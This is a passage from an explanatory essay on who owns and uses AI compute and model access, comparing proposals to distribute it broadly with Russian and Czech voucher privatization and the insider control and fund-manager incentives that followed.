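# Broad Distribution and Concentration of Control over AI Compute and Model Access

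## What can be spread, and who holds AI compute now

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), broad distribution means giving many people or institutions some of the computing power or model access that a few companies now hold, or shares in those companies. Its advocates hope this will keep control from concentrating in a few hands. Governments have tried to distribute other assets broadly, such as state factories, public utilities and oil revenue, and the results are the best evidence on whether broad distribution lasts. That evidence is indirect, because a share in a factory differs from a share of computing power in ways that may change the outcome.

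### Compute and the two ways to reach a model

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells the best-known ones, while Google and Amazon design their own, called the TPU and Trainium. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so owners install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply power and cooling. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three firms make most of the fast memory inside them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for etching the circuits. Even if a program gave everyone chips, those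 same few firms would still make the next generation.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer feeds it vast amounts of text and other data while thousands of chips work together for weeks, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model predicts well. Running the model, which the industry calls inference, uses the finished weights to answer a request. One answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but the requests add up. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between running models for around a billion users and doing research and training. If compute were distributed widely, a person could run a model with a modest share, but training a leading model would still require many chips under unified control.

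Most people can use an AI model only through its owner's servers. The owner sets the price and the rules, and can change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and keep a copy, whatever the developer later decides. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). People who hold the weights still need chips, and if they rent them from a cloud company, they depend on that company instead of the model's owner.

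### Income, votes, use and command

A scheme can distribute four separate things: income rights, votes, use, and physical command of the hardware. Income rights are a claim to the money an asset earns, such as dividends or rent. Votes let a holder help choose a company's directors and approve its larger decisions. Use means being able to run one's own work on the chips or send requests to the model. Physical command belongs to whoever operates the data center and can decide which jobs run, admit or lock out customers, and switch the machines off. Votes and command are both control rights, but voters control the hardware only indirectly, through directors and managers.

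Suppose a pension fund buys a data center on behalf of ten thousand members, including Maria, a retired teacher who receives a small share of the rent each month. The fund's managers cast the votes at the company that holds the building. That company leases all its chips to an AI developer, whose engineers choose which models to train on them. A contractor runs the site, and its staff can lock the doors or cut the power. Maria receives income from chips she partly owns, but she can't use them, vote at the company, or physically control the site. Her neighbor, who pays the developer $20 a month for a chatbot, can use the chips but has no income from them and no vote. Maria's income could grow every year for a decade without giving her any say over what the chips do.

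The largest data centers already split these rights. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and that is now part of SpaceX, built two of them in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI counts its chips as xAI's because xAI operates it. In 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor and the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). xAI now receives the income from Colossus 1, while Anthropic uses the data center.

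### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that these five hyperscalers, companies with very large fleets of data centers, together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which convert different kinds of chips into a number of Nvidia H100s. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Google held about 5 million, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta held about a tenth.

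Everyone else has far less. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI about 550,000. All Chinese companies together had bought just over 5% of the world total through official channels, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records show that 72% of the compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. National programs outside the United States, which Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", accounted for about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects, although the name suggests state ownership.

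No company publishes a full list of its chips, so these figures are inferred. For Nvidia, the biggest supplier, Epoch starts with the company's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It divides that half among the five hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. After this check, Epoch raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% to about 13%, because a constant share would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's investment fell in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design themselves. It converts between chip types by comparing their peak rates of low-precision operations. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3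 million H100s.

Each step adds error. Peak speed on paper is an imperfect guide to performance on real work, and for most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data, the top is about twice the bottom. The totals include chips in warehouses or awaiting installation, and Epoch does not subtract retired chips. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice, once as Oracle's and again under "Other". The duplicates were 5% of the world total, enough to lower the five companies' combined share by about three percentage points. The eight-point rise in that share since early 2024 therefore deserves some caution. It is much more certain that the five hold a majority, because Nvidia says about half of its data center sales go to these firms, and two of them own nearly all the TPUs and Trainium chips in the data.

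Epoch also uses "ownership" more loosely than the legal term, to describe which companies control the chips. It attributes a data center to the technology company that runs it, even if outside investors own part of it or lenders hold the chips as collateral, and it attributes rented compute to the cloud company that rents it out. The 71% is therefore closer to a measure of physical control than of financial ownership. All five hyperscalers are publicly traded, and millions of people hold their shares directly or through funds, so income from this compute already reaches far more people than the power to direct it does.

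The 71% estimate runs only through the end of 2025, because Epoch had not finalized its figures for early 2026 when it made the calculation. The stock has grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, half as much TPU capacity as Google held at the end of 2025. It is less clear whether the hyperscalers' share is rising or falling in 2026. Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside buyers, including Anthropic.

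### Who uses the chips

The developers of the most capable models, known as frontier labs, are mostly tenants. OpenAI rents its compute chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google and, since 2026, from CoreWeave and SpaceX. Virtually none of the chips they use belong to them. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs draw on their parent companies' fleets, but they compete for them with advertising systems, other products and, at Google, paying cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates what the five largest developers were using in December 2025:

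| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet, with some rented |
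| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centers |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, divides the power by what each type of chip draws in a working server, and gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A second calculation, from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure is less well supported because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore gives it a wider range and checks it against an Amazon campus in Indiana, where Amazon built about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic. The ranges for OpenAI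 and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold 20 million by then, but not all of them were running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used about 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running and the developers used about half. Epoch AI, working from slightly earlier estimates, concluded in May 2026 that the frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to systems that choose which social media posts and advertisements people see, smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

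Use is therefore more widely spread than ownership, at least comparing the top five on each side. The gap may close, because OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. In a deliberately simple projection from those rates, Epoch assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the world. Their share after *t* years is then 20% × (4/3)^*t*, or about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. The labs would run into the limits of chip production on the way, so either their growth would have to slow or total production would have to speed up. Spending has followed the same pattern so far. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

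A large tenant also has less control over compute than an owner. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, using compute that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably could not redirect those chips to its research. A lease secures the use of hardware for a term, and the owner decides what happens when the term ends.

### Why concentration worries people, and what to ask of each scheme

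Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the worst case as one in which AI gives a single actor or small group enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. In their view, exclusive access to the strongest systems might let a small group seize power. Control of chips is another route, because whoever controls compute that governments and industries depend on can dictate terms to them. A third route matters for proposals to spread AI: a developer could make its models available to everyone and still capture almost all of the economic gain. Others worry that spreading control of AI also spreads the capacity for harm. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, and users who modify the model may remove its built-in restrictions. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights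 and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so an ability that appears in a few laboratories soon becomes available to nearly anyone. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that closed models led open-weight ones by six to seven months in hacking and cyber defense in October 2026.

Five questions make it possible to compare a Russian privatization voucher with a grant of computing time:

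- What did people receive: income, votes, use or hardware?
- Could they sell it?
- Who pooled the holdings, if anyone did?
- Who directed the pool?
- How concentrated was control afterward?

Compute may differ from company shares because a holder's fraction of it shrinks quickly. A company share lasts as long as the company, and a holder who does nothing normally keeps about the same fraction of the company from one year to the next. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so anyone who began that year with 1% of it and added nothing ended the year with a third of 1%. Chips also age. For leading designs, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. A government that wanted to keep compute widely distributed would have to keep handing it out.

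## Russia's privatization vouchers, 1992 to 1996

In October 1992 the Russian government began offering every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. President Boris Yeltsin said the country needed "millions of private owners, not a handful of millionaires", in an address quoted in Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*. By the end of June 1994, between 12,000 and 14,000 medium-sized and large companies had passed to private owners. These companies employed about half of Russia's industrial workers, and about 40 million people owned shares in them or in investment funds, according to Lieberman and Nellis (1995), in *Russia*, a World Bank volume. Most of the companies were still run by the managers who had run them for the state.

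### Why the government chose vouchers

Governments in Western Europe and Latin America had usually sold state companies for cash. But Russia had more than 25,000 companies to privatize, few citizens had savings, and the people who did have money were mostly black-market traders and former Communist officials. In *Voucher privatization*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) concede that cash auctions would have been better at finding capable owners, but argue that voters would never have accepted low-priced sales to "communists, criminals, and foreigners". All three had advised the Russian government on the program they were defending.

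Vouchers were also quick. Selling companies individually, at a few a month, would have taken a century by one estimate, while managers went on stealing from the companies the state still owned. Vouchers were hard to cancel, too, because the less reformist cabinet that came to power in the winter of 1992–93 could not stop the program without making nearly every family's vouchers worthless.

The designers considered a Polish plan, in which a handful of state-sponsored funds would hold large blocks of shares on behalf of citizens. They rejected it partly because they expected such funds to lobby for subsidies instead of pressing companies to reform, and partly because managers would have fought any plan that put a powerful shareholder over them.

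About 150 million people could collect a voucher at a local savings bank for 25 rubles, or about five cents, and they had collected almost 97% of the vouchers by the end of January 1993. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles. Its holder could exchange it for shares at an auction, give it to an investment fund in return for shares in the fund, or sell it. Russia let citizens trade their vouchers, unlike Czechoslovakia, Lithuania and Mongolia. The designers reasoned that poor people who needed money would sell even if the law forbade it, and would get a fairer price on an open market. They also wanted some concentration of ownership, with investors gathering vouchers in bulk, because a shareholder with a large block has a reason to watch the managers.

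People who sold their vouchers got little for them. Within two months the market price had fallen 60% below face value, and through the first half of 1993 a voucher generally cost less than $10. The price passed $20 that November, after Yeltsin had defeated a parliament hostile to his reforms. Only 40 million people were shareholders when the program ended, out of some 150 million who could have taken part. Some of the gap is due to families pooling their vouchers, and much of the rest is probably due to people selling theirs.

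### How an auction set the number of shares

Officials first turned each state enterprise into a company whose shares all belonged to the state. Managers and workers then bought their portion at a special price. Next, regional officials auctioned another block, on average 22% of the company, and accepted only vouchers.

Most bidders handed in their vouchers without naming a price. Officials divided the shares on offer by the number of vouchers they received, so every voucher bought the same amount. If a company offered 1,000 shares, each voucher bought 25 shares when people submitted 40 vouchers, and a quarter of a share when they submitted 4,000. Every bidder got something, and people could bid without knowing what the company was worth.

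A bidder could instead ask for a certain number of shares and name the highest price he would pay. Officials then looked for the price *p*, in vouchers per share, that satisfied

*V*/*p* + *Q*(*p*) = *N*

where *N* is the number of shares on offer, *V* is the number of vouchers that came without conditions, and *Q*(*p*) is the number of shares wanted by bidders willing to pay at least *p*. Suppose a company offers 1,000 shares and small holders submit 400 vouchers. On their own they would get 2.5 shares per voucher. If an investor also asks for 200 shares at up to 0.6 vouchers each, the price settles at half a voucher per share: the small holders get 800 shares, two for each voucher, and the investor pays 100 vouchers for the other 200. In practice fewer than 2% of bidders used this option. Even large investors thought the shares were so cheap that they handed in their vouchers and took whatever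 came.

Managers soon found a weakness in the rule. The price depended on how many vouchers were submitted, so anyone who could keep half of them away doubled the number of shares each remaining voucher bought.

The auction prices were very low. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, calculated that the auctions valued ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees, at about $16 million, and all of Russian industry at $5 billion to $10 billion, roughly the value of one large American corporation. Russian manufacturers were worth about $100 per employee, compared with $100,000 in the United States. Russian wages were about a tenth of Western wages, which might explain a tenfold difference. The three economists attributed the remaining factor of a hundred to buyers' expectations that workers would take much of a company's earnings as wages and benefits, managers would sell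 its assets to their own businesses, and the government would tax or regulate away more. The prices implied that these groups would take about 99% of the value, leaving almost nothing for outside shareholders, including citizens.

### Cheap shares for managers and workers

Managers and workers chose among three packages. Under the first, workers received 25% of the shares free, without voting rights, and top managers could buy 5%. The second let managers and workers together buy 51% of the shares, with voting rights. The third let managers buy up to 40% if they promised to keep the company out of bankruptcy. By July 1993, 78% of companies had chosen the second package and 21% the first. The second package was priced at 1.7 times the July 1992 book value of the company's assets, but prices in Russia rose about 2,500% in 1992, so the sum was soon trivial. Workers could pay it in cash, in vouchers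 or out of the company's retained earnings.

The reformers gave away so much because they had little choice. Managers already controlled the state companies in practice and had a strong lobby in parliament, and most privatization was voluntary, since a company's own managers and workers filed the plan. Other groups in parliament wanted workers to own everything. The 51% package won over enough of the workers' side for the reformers to defeat the managers who opposed any privatization. Lieberman and Nellis judge that little privatization would have happened if officials had treated insiders like any other buyer.

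Joseph Blasi and Katharina Pistor, two researchers at the privatization agency, surveyed managers at 55 companies about share ownership after some trading had taken place. In Blasi's sample, managers and workers held 70% on average, outsiders 14% and the state 16%. In Pistor's, which covered larger companies, the figures were 61%, 19% and 19%. These figures are self-reported, and some managers may have had reasons to misstate them. Across the whole program, managers and workers typically held 60% to 65%, and individuals and funds perhaps 20%.

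### How managers gained control

Managers owned about 17% of the average company in Blasi's sample, and workers about 53%. Managers could therefore run the company as they liked if they bought more shares, kept outsiders out, and made sure the workers voted with them or sold to them.

Because vouchers were tradable, managers could buy them, sometimes with money borrowed from their companies, and bid them at their own companies' auctions. According to Economics Observatory, some managers tried to keep rivals away by holding the auction in a remote place or having gangsters turn bidders back. The managers of a hotel in central Moscow disguised its name in the auction list, but it still sold for one of the highest prices of the program's first months. Some managers also pressed workers to sell them their shares. Others signed trust agreements that gave them the workers' votes, or threatened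 to dismiss anyone who voted for a challenger.

An outsider who bought shares anyway could find them worth little. Managers refused to enter purchases in the shareholder register, rigged votes, and physically threatened challengers at meetings. Some illegally rewrote the company's charter to give each shareholder one vote regardless of holding, so that a few hundred loyal workers could outvote an investor with a third of the shares.

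Outsiders did sometimes gather large blocks of shares, as the designers had hoped. At ZIL, seven investors who seemed to have business ties with one another bought nearly all of the 30% on offer. ZIL's head then asked Yeltsin to keep a "golden share" for the state, with a veto over major decisions. A graduate of Harvard Business School bought 6% of the Vladimir Tractor Works, where he had once been chief financial officer, and ran for the top job. He lost but got a seat on the board. At a Moscow furniture factory, investment funds joined with the deputy manager to remove the manager and sell its valuable city-center site. When shareholders in the far-eastern region of Primorsky Krai voted out a couple of managers, the regional government temporarily halted privatization.

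Free trading helped both sides, but managers had the advantage because they ran the company, kept the list of its owners and could fire many of the employees who held votes. In most companies control stayed with the managers throughout, and the vouchers gave them legal title to what they already ran. A company that operates a data center for many distant owners would begin with a similar advantage.

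### Why the voucher funds had little influence

People who did not want to choose a company could hand their vouchers to a fund, and many did. Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, a summary of research on the subject, reports that about 500 active funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers. The five largest held about 27% of that share, or roughly 6% of all vouchers.

Despite their large pool of vouchers, the funds ended up with only 5.7% of the shares in the privatized companies, because they had to bid at open auctions while insiders bought at much lower prices in closed sales. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski (1995), in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 funds that made up 69% of the sector by size and held shares in about 5,000 companies. They concluded that the funds had little effect on how companies were run and could rarely replace a manager.

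The survey's details help explain why. Galbithink's *Data on Size Distribution of Russian Voucher Funds' Ownership Stakes* shows that a fund held less than 5% of the company in 57% of cases and more than a quarter in fewer than 2%. Almost half of the fund managers got regular financial data from only some of their companies or from none. A third rated the data they got as poor, and fewer than 1% rated it good, according to Galbithink's *Access to Enterprise Financial Data*. With stakes this small, a fund needed allies, and the state and the workers were seldom willing. Two thirds of the funds named management among their most cooperative partners, and half named the state among the least cooperative, according to Galbithink's *Data on Russian Voucher Fund Allies*. The funds therefore depended most on the company managers they were supposed to supervise. Fund managers also had reasons to put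 their own interests before those of their investors, a problem that became much larger in the Czech Republic.

### The loans-for-shares sales

The Russians who became known as "oligarchs" mostly got their companies through loans to the government rather than through vouchers. In late 1995 the government was short of money and expected a hard presidential election the next summer. It borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen and gave them shares in 12 large companies as security. If it did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government did not repay, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves.

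These auctions were rigged even more openly than the voucher ones. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, describes how winners often turned out to be front companies for the auctioneers, and how officials disqualified rivals on technicalities. Surgutneftegaz, an oil company, held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport happened to close that day. The company's own pension fund won. Treisman compared what the state received with the market value of the shares:

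| Company | Shares pledged | Winner | Discount on October 1995 price | Discount on August–September 1996 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky, banker | 45% | 46% |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | Boris Berezovsky, businessman | 16% | 53% |
| Norilsk Nickel (metals) | 38% | Vladimir Potanin, banker | 13% | 28% |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | Its own managers | 69% | 89% |
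| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | Its own managers | 89% | 88% |

The government largely kept the biggest oil and metals companies out of the voucher program, so the fortunes of Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Potanin are poor evidence that vouchers failed. The main exception was Gazprom, the gas monopoly. Almost 59% of its shares were exchanged for vouchers, and by Treisman's estimate those shares were worth more than all the stakes in the loans-for-shares sales combined.

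Gazprom is better evidence against the vouchers than the loans-for-shares sales are. The company acquired 10% of its own shares with vouchers and later sold them at very low prices to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its executives. Its chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, sat on the board and had arranged the rules so that only a unanimous board vote could remove him, which let him block his own removal. Treisman finds that Soviet-era managers could usually secure control more effectively through worker buyouts and voucher auctions than through loans for shares. Only eight of the 87 Russians on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008 had anything to do with the loans-for-shares sales.

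Treisman also partly defends the sales themselves. He accepts that the way officials ran them looked corrupt, but notes that the stakes came to only 8% to 10% of the Russian stock market. Most of the outsiders' discounts were also within the normal range for privatizations, which had underpriced shares by an average of 34% in ten other emerging markets. Buyers were taking a risk too, because many people expected a Communist to win the 1996 election and cancel the sales. Afterward the new owners ran their companies well. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose 62% at the companies that outsiders had bought, 46% at the two that their own managers had bought, and 15% at three state-owned companies. The outsiders' companies had begun with lower productivity than the others, so the outsiders had not just picked the best ones.

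This evidence concerns how efficiently the companies ran, not how many people controlled them. Treisman himself says the gains came after the new owners had squeezed out small shareholders, partly by issuing new shares that diluted everyone else's stakes. He does think people exaggerated the oligarchs' reach. Berezovsky said in 1996 that he and six other bankers controlled half of the economy, but the industrial companies they were involved in had revenue equal to about 6% of national output. Even with generous allowances, Treisman doubts that the true share was above 15%.

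### Whether law or distribution should come first

Boycko and colleagues defended rapid privatization on political grounds. They argued that state managers were already stealing, that opponents of reform could return to power at any moment, and that a large class of owners would resist attempts by politicians to take their companies back. In their view, the reformers had to distribute ownership while they could and improve the law afterward.

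Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, three lawyers who had advised on the reforms and supported rapid privatization, concluded in 2000 that Russia had privatized its large companies too early. They argued that a country should first build institutions that prevent self-dealing, in which the person who controls a company makes deals with himself at its expense. For example, the manager of an oil company can sell its oil at half price to a trading firm he owns, which resells it at full price. The oil company then shows no profit, and the other shareholders get no dividend. Where courts and regulators cannot stop this, a controller may earn more by draining the company than by improving it, and he can spend some of the proceeds on blocking laws that would restrain him.

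In a paper published while the program was still running, Boycko and colleagues estimated that insiders and the government would take 99% of shareholders' wealth, which closely fits this diagnosis. The two sides disagree about whether newly rich owners will want secure property, and so eventually press for good courts and honest accounts, or will profit from weak law and defend it. Yukos did both under Khodorkovsky, using tricks against its minority shareholders until he had consolidated control, then adopting international accounting standards and appointing independent directors to attract foreign investors. This gives some support to the idea that private ownership leads to better law, but the reform came too late for the people whose shares had lost their value.

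If a government builds its courts before it privatizes, managers keep stealing in the meantime. According to Treisman, the worst asset stripping of the 1990s involved companies in which the state still held a large stake, such as Gazprom and the airline Aeroflot. Defenders of fast privatization also point to Ukraine, which privatized its large companies more slowly than Russia and still ended up with oligarchs. In 2004 its government sold Kryvorizhstal, the country's largest steel mill, for about $800 million to a group that included the president's son-in-law. A new government took the mill back and resold it the next year for $4.8 billion. Ukraine's experience shows that delay alone does not prevent insider deals, but it does not test the case for putting law first, because Ukraine did not build the legal institutions while it waited.

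Compute might be less exposed to self-dealing, depending on what people receive. A shareholder cannot easily tell that a manager has sold the company's output to himself too cheaply, but a person entitled to an hour on a chip knows whether the job ran. If people received a share of a data center's income instead, they would depend on honest accounts just as Russian shareholders did, and the operator could lease the chips at a low price to another company it owns.

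Broad distribution did not lead the public to see the new owners as legitimate either. In a survey of 28 post-communist countries that Treisman cites, 18.5% of Russians thought privatized companies should simply stay with their current owners, close to the average of 19%. Yegor Gaidar, who was acting prime minister when the voucher program began, later said of his team that "we were naive" in an interview in the University of Oregon's *Up for Debate*.

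In their 1994 paper, Boycko and colleagues warned that companies sold cheaply to a few rich people would become tempting targets for renationalization. From 2003 the government broke up Yukos through enormous tax claims, and the state oil company Rosneft took over its main assets. Gazprom, by then under firm state control, bought Sibneft in 2005. According to *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around*, a 2010 opinion piece in The Moscow Times, the loans-for-shares sales were the most economically successful part of Russia's privatization, but political acceptance turned out to matter more.

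## Czech vouchers and the investment funds that gathered them

Czechoslovakia began its voucher program in the same year as Russia, but it gave company managers and workers no cheap shares. Most citizens handed their vouchers to investment funds, and within four years about 15 funds held most of the shares on the Prague stock exchange. Russian funds had been too weak to influence the companies they invested in. Czech funds had enough votes to do so, but the people who directed the funds were the problem. After Slovakia separated in January 1993, only the Czech Republic continued the program.

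### How citizens bid for shares

Any citizen over 18 could buy a book of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, about $40, or a week's average wage. Holders could use the points only to buy shares in the companies on offer, and the government outlawed trade in the points. About 6 million Czechs, three quarters of those eligible, took part in each of two waves, in 1992 and 1994. Filer and Hanousek report in *Informational Content of Prices Set Using Excess Demand* that a typical participant acquired shares worth about $1,300 in each wave, more than four months' wages.

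In Russia the number of vouchers submitted set the price. Czech officials instead announced a price in points and changed it between rounds. In the first wave, shares in all 988 companies started at 33.3 points each, so one book could buy 30 shares. People and funds then stated how many shares they wanted at that price. Suppose a company offered 1,000 shares:

- If bidders asked for 900, everyone got what they had asked for, and the other 100 shares went into the next round.
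- If individuals asked for 500 and funds for 600, the individuals got all 500 and the funds divided the remaining 500, or 83% of their request. Officials used this rule when demand exceeded supply by less than a quarter and the funds could get at least 80% of what they wanted.
- If bidders asked for 1,300, nobody got any. Officials raised the price and offered all 1,000 shares again.

In the first round, demand ranged from less than 1% of the shares on offer at companies such as regional bus operators to 145 times the number available at luxury hotels and spas. By the fifth and last round, a share in either of two bus companies was priced at 1.67 points, while a share in any of several hotels was priced at 1,000 points, the full contents of one person's voucher book.

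Filer and Hanousek compared the points prices with the shares' later stock market prices. Professional bidders could tell which companies were underpriced in the first round, but not after two or three price changes, because by then the points prices reflected what they knew. Citizens who chose their own shares therefore had a fair chance in the later rounds, and the bidding does not explain the losses that followed.

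### A promise to buy the shares back

The government originally planned no role for funds. It expected citizens to choose companies themselves, but few showed interest. *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* (Kyn 1992), a Prague lecture by an economist who had emigrated to the United States, reports that fewer than a million people had registered by the first deadline, at the end of 1991. In January 1992, Harvard Capital and Consulting, a private start-up run by the financier Viktor Kožený, guaranteed to buy back its customers' shares at a fixed minimum price. Other funds followed, with guarantees ranging from 10,000 crowns to 15,000 or more, at least ten times the price of a voucher book. Registration offices ran out of forms, and by the second half of February more than 8 million people had registered, compared with the 2 to 4 million officials had expected.

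Kyn blamed the slow start on the ban on trading. Because nobody could legally sell a book, people had no market price to judge its value by, and they did not believe politicians who told them it was valuable. In one small town, agents had been buying books for 350 crowns each, mostly from Roma. Kyn thought the sellers would have refused if they had seen an open market price of, say, 15,000 crowns. Russia's experience suggests he was too hopeful about the price, since Russians could trade their vouchers freely and still got little for them, but a legal market would at least have shown sellers that 350 crowns was a poor offer.

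The funds collected about 72% of the points in the first wave. In *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (2020), Šuterová gives the following figures for how unevenly the funds shared them:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Czech funds taking part | 265 | 349 |
| Points given to funds, as a share of all points | 72% | 63.5% |
| Ten largest funds' share of the funds' points | 56% | 35% |
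| Ten largest management companies' share of the funds' points | 67% | 51% |

The last row matters most, because one management company could run several funds. Ten companies directed close to half of the points in the first wave and about a third in the second. All of Russia's funds together had collected a smaller share than the ten companies did in either wave. Kyn noticed that critics who had complained that vouchers would create millions of owners too small to matter soon warned of monopoly instead.

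By the spring of 1996, about 15 funds owned two thirds of all the shares on the Prague exchange, according to *Governance Czech-Up*, an article in the investor relations trade magazine IR Impact. Czech law limited a fund to 20% of any one company, and for a time it let funds with the same founder hold up to 40% between them. Many funds evaded the limit by merging. Others allied with individuals, who could own as much as they liked. Harvard, whose 800,000 customers had given Kožený control of about 15% of the exchange, joined forces with the American financier Michael Dingman. At the paper company Sepap, the two won 57% of the shareholders' votes, put their allies on the board and removed the top five executives.

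### Banks that the state still controlled

Harvard was unusual among the big funds because no bank backed it. According to Fitzsimmons (2002), *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance*, the five largest fund groups managed 38% of the voucher points in the first wave. Apart from Harvard, these groups belonged to three banks (Česká spořitelna, Investiční banka and Komerční banka) and an insurer, Česká pojišťovna.

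The state still held large stakes in the banks. It sold part of Komerční banka, the country's largest commercial bank, through vouchers but kept control and majority ownership. Snyder and Kormendi's *The Czech Republic's Commercial Bank* (1996) calls this the main feature of the deal. In April 1998 the state still held 49% of Komerční banka and 45% of Česká spořitelna, according to Euromoney's *Eastern Europe* (1998). The French bank Société Générale took over Komerční banka only in October 2001, according to the Czech National Bank's *Société Générale/Komerční banka*.

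A person who gave her voucher points to a fund sponsored by Komerční banka received shares in the fund. The fund owned shares in companies, and a management company set up by the bank chose the investments and cast the votes. The bank's largest shareholder was the state, so although the government had given its companies away, it was still at the top of the chain through which managers voted many of the shares.

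These links gave ministers a means of influence, though they don't prove that ministers told fund managers how to vote. The banks had their own motives, because they lent money to the companies their funds partly owned and could often earn more by staying on good terms with a company's managers than by having a fund replace them. Fitzsimmons reports that the leading bank funds each held shares in a few hundred companies, while the leading private funds held 40 or 50. Each company was a possible customer for the bank, but a fund could hardly supervise hundreds of them.

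The banks' lending also did damage. Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001, *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*) found that the larger privatized companies had privileged access to loans from state-controlled banks, which had little incentive to collect them. Some of the people who controlled these companies borrowed heavily with no intention of repaying and spent the money on themselves. The state's return as an indirect owner gave companies easy credit and little supervision.

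### Why fund managers had little reason to improve companies

Advisers had expected the funds, as large shareholders, to supervise company managers. David Ellerman, in *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds*, doubted that this would work, because the person making the decisions would get almost none of the gain. Suppose a fund owns 30% of a company, and the firm that manages the fund earns a fee of 3% of the fund's assets. If the manager works hard and raises the company's value by $100, the fund's assets grow by $30, and the fee grows by

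$100 × 0.30 × 0.03 = $0.90.

The other shareholders get $70 and the fund's investors get nearly all of the remaining $30. A Western holding company that owned 90% or more of the same company would keep at least $90, a hundred times the fund manager's reward. The Czech limits reduced that reward further, to 40 cents with a 20% stake and a 2% fee, the legal maximum for a fixed fee.

If the manager arranges for the company to overpay a firm he owns by $100, he gains $100 and loses 90 cents in fees. Unless he expects to be caught, he makes about 110 times as much by taking $100 from the company as by earning $100 for it.

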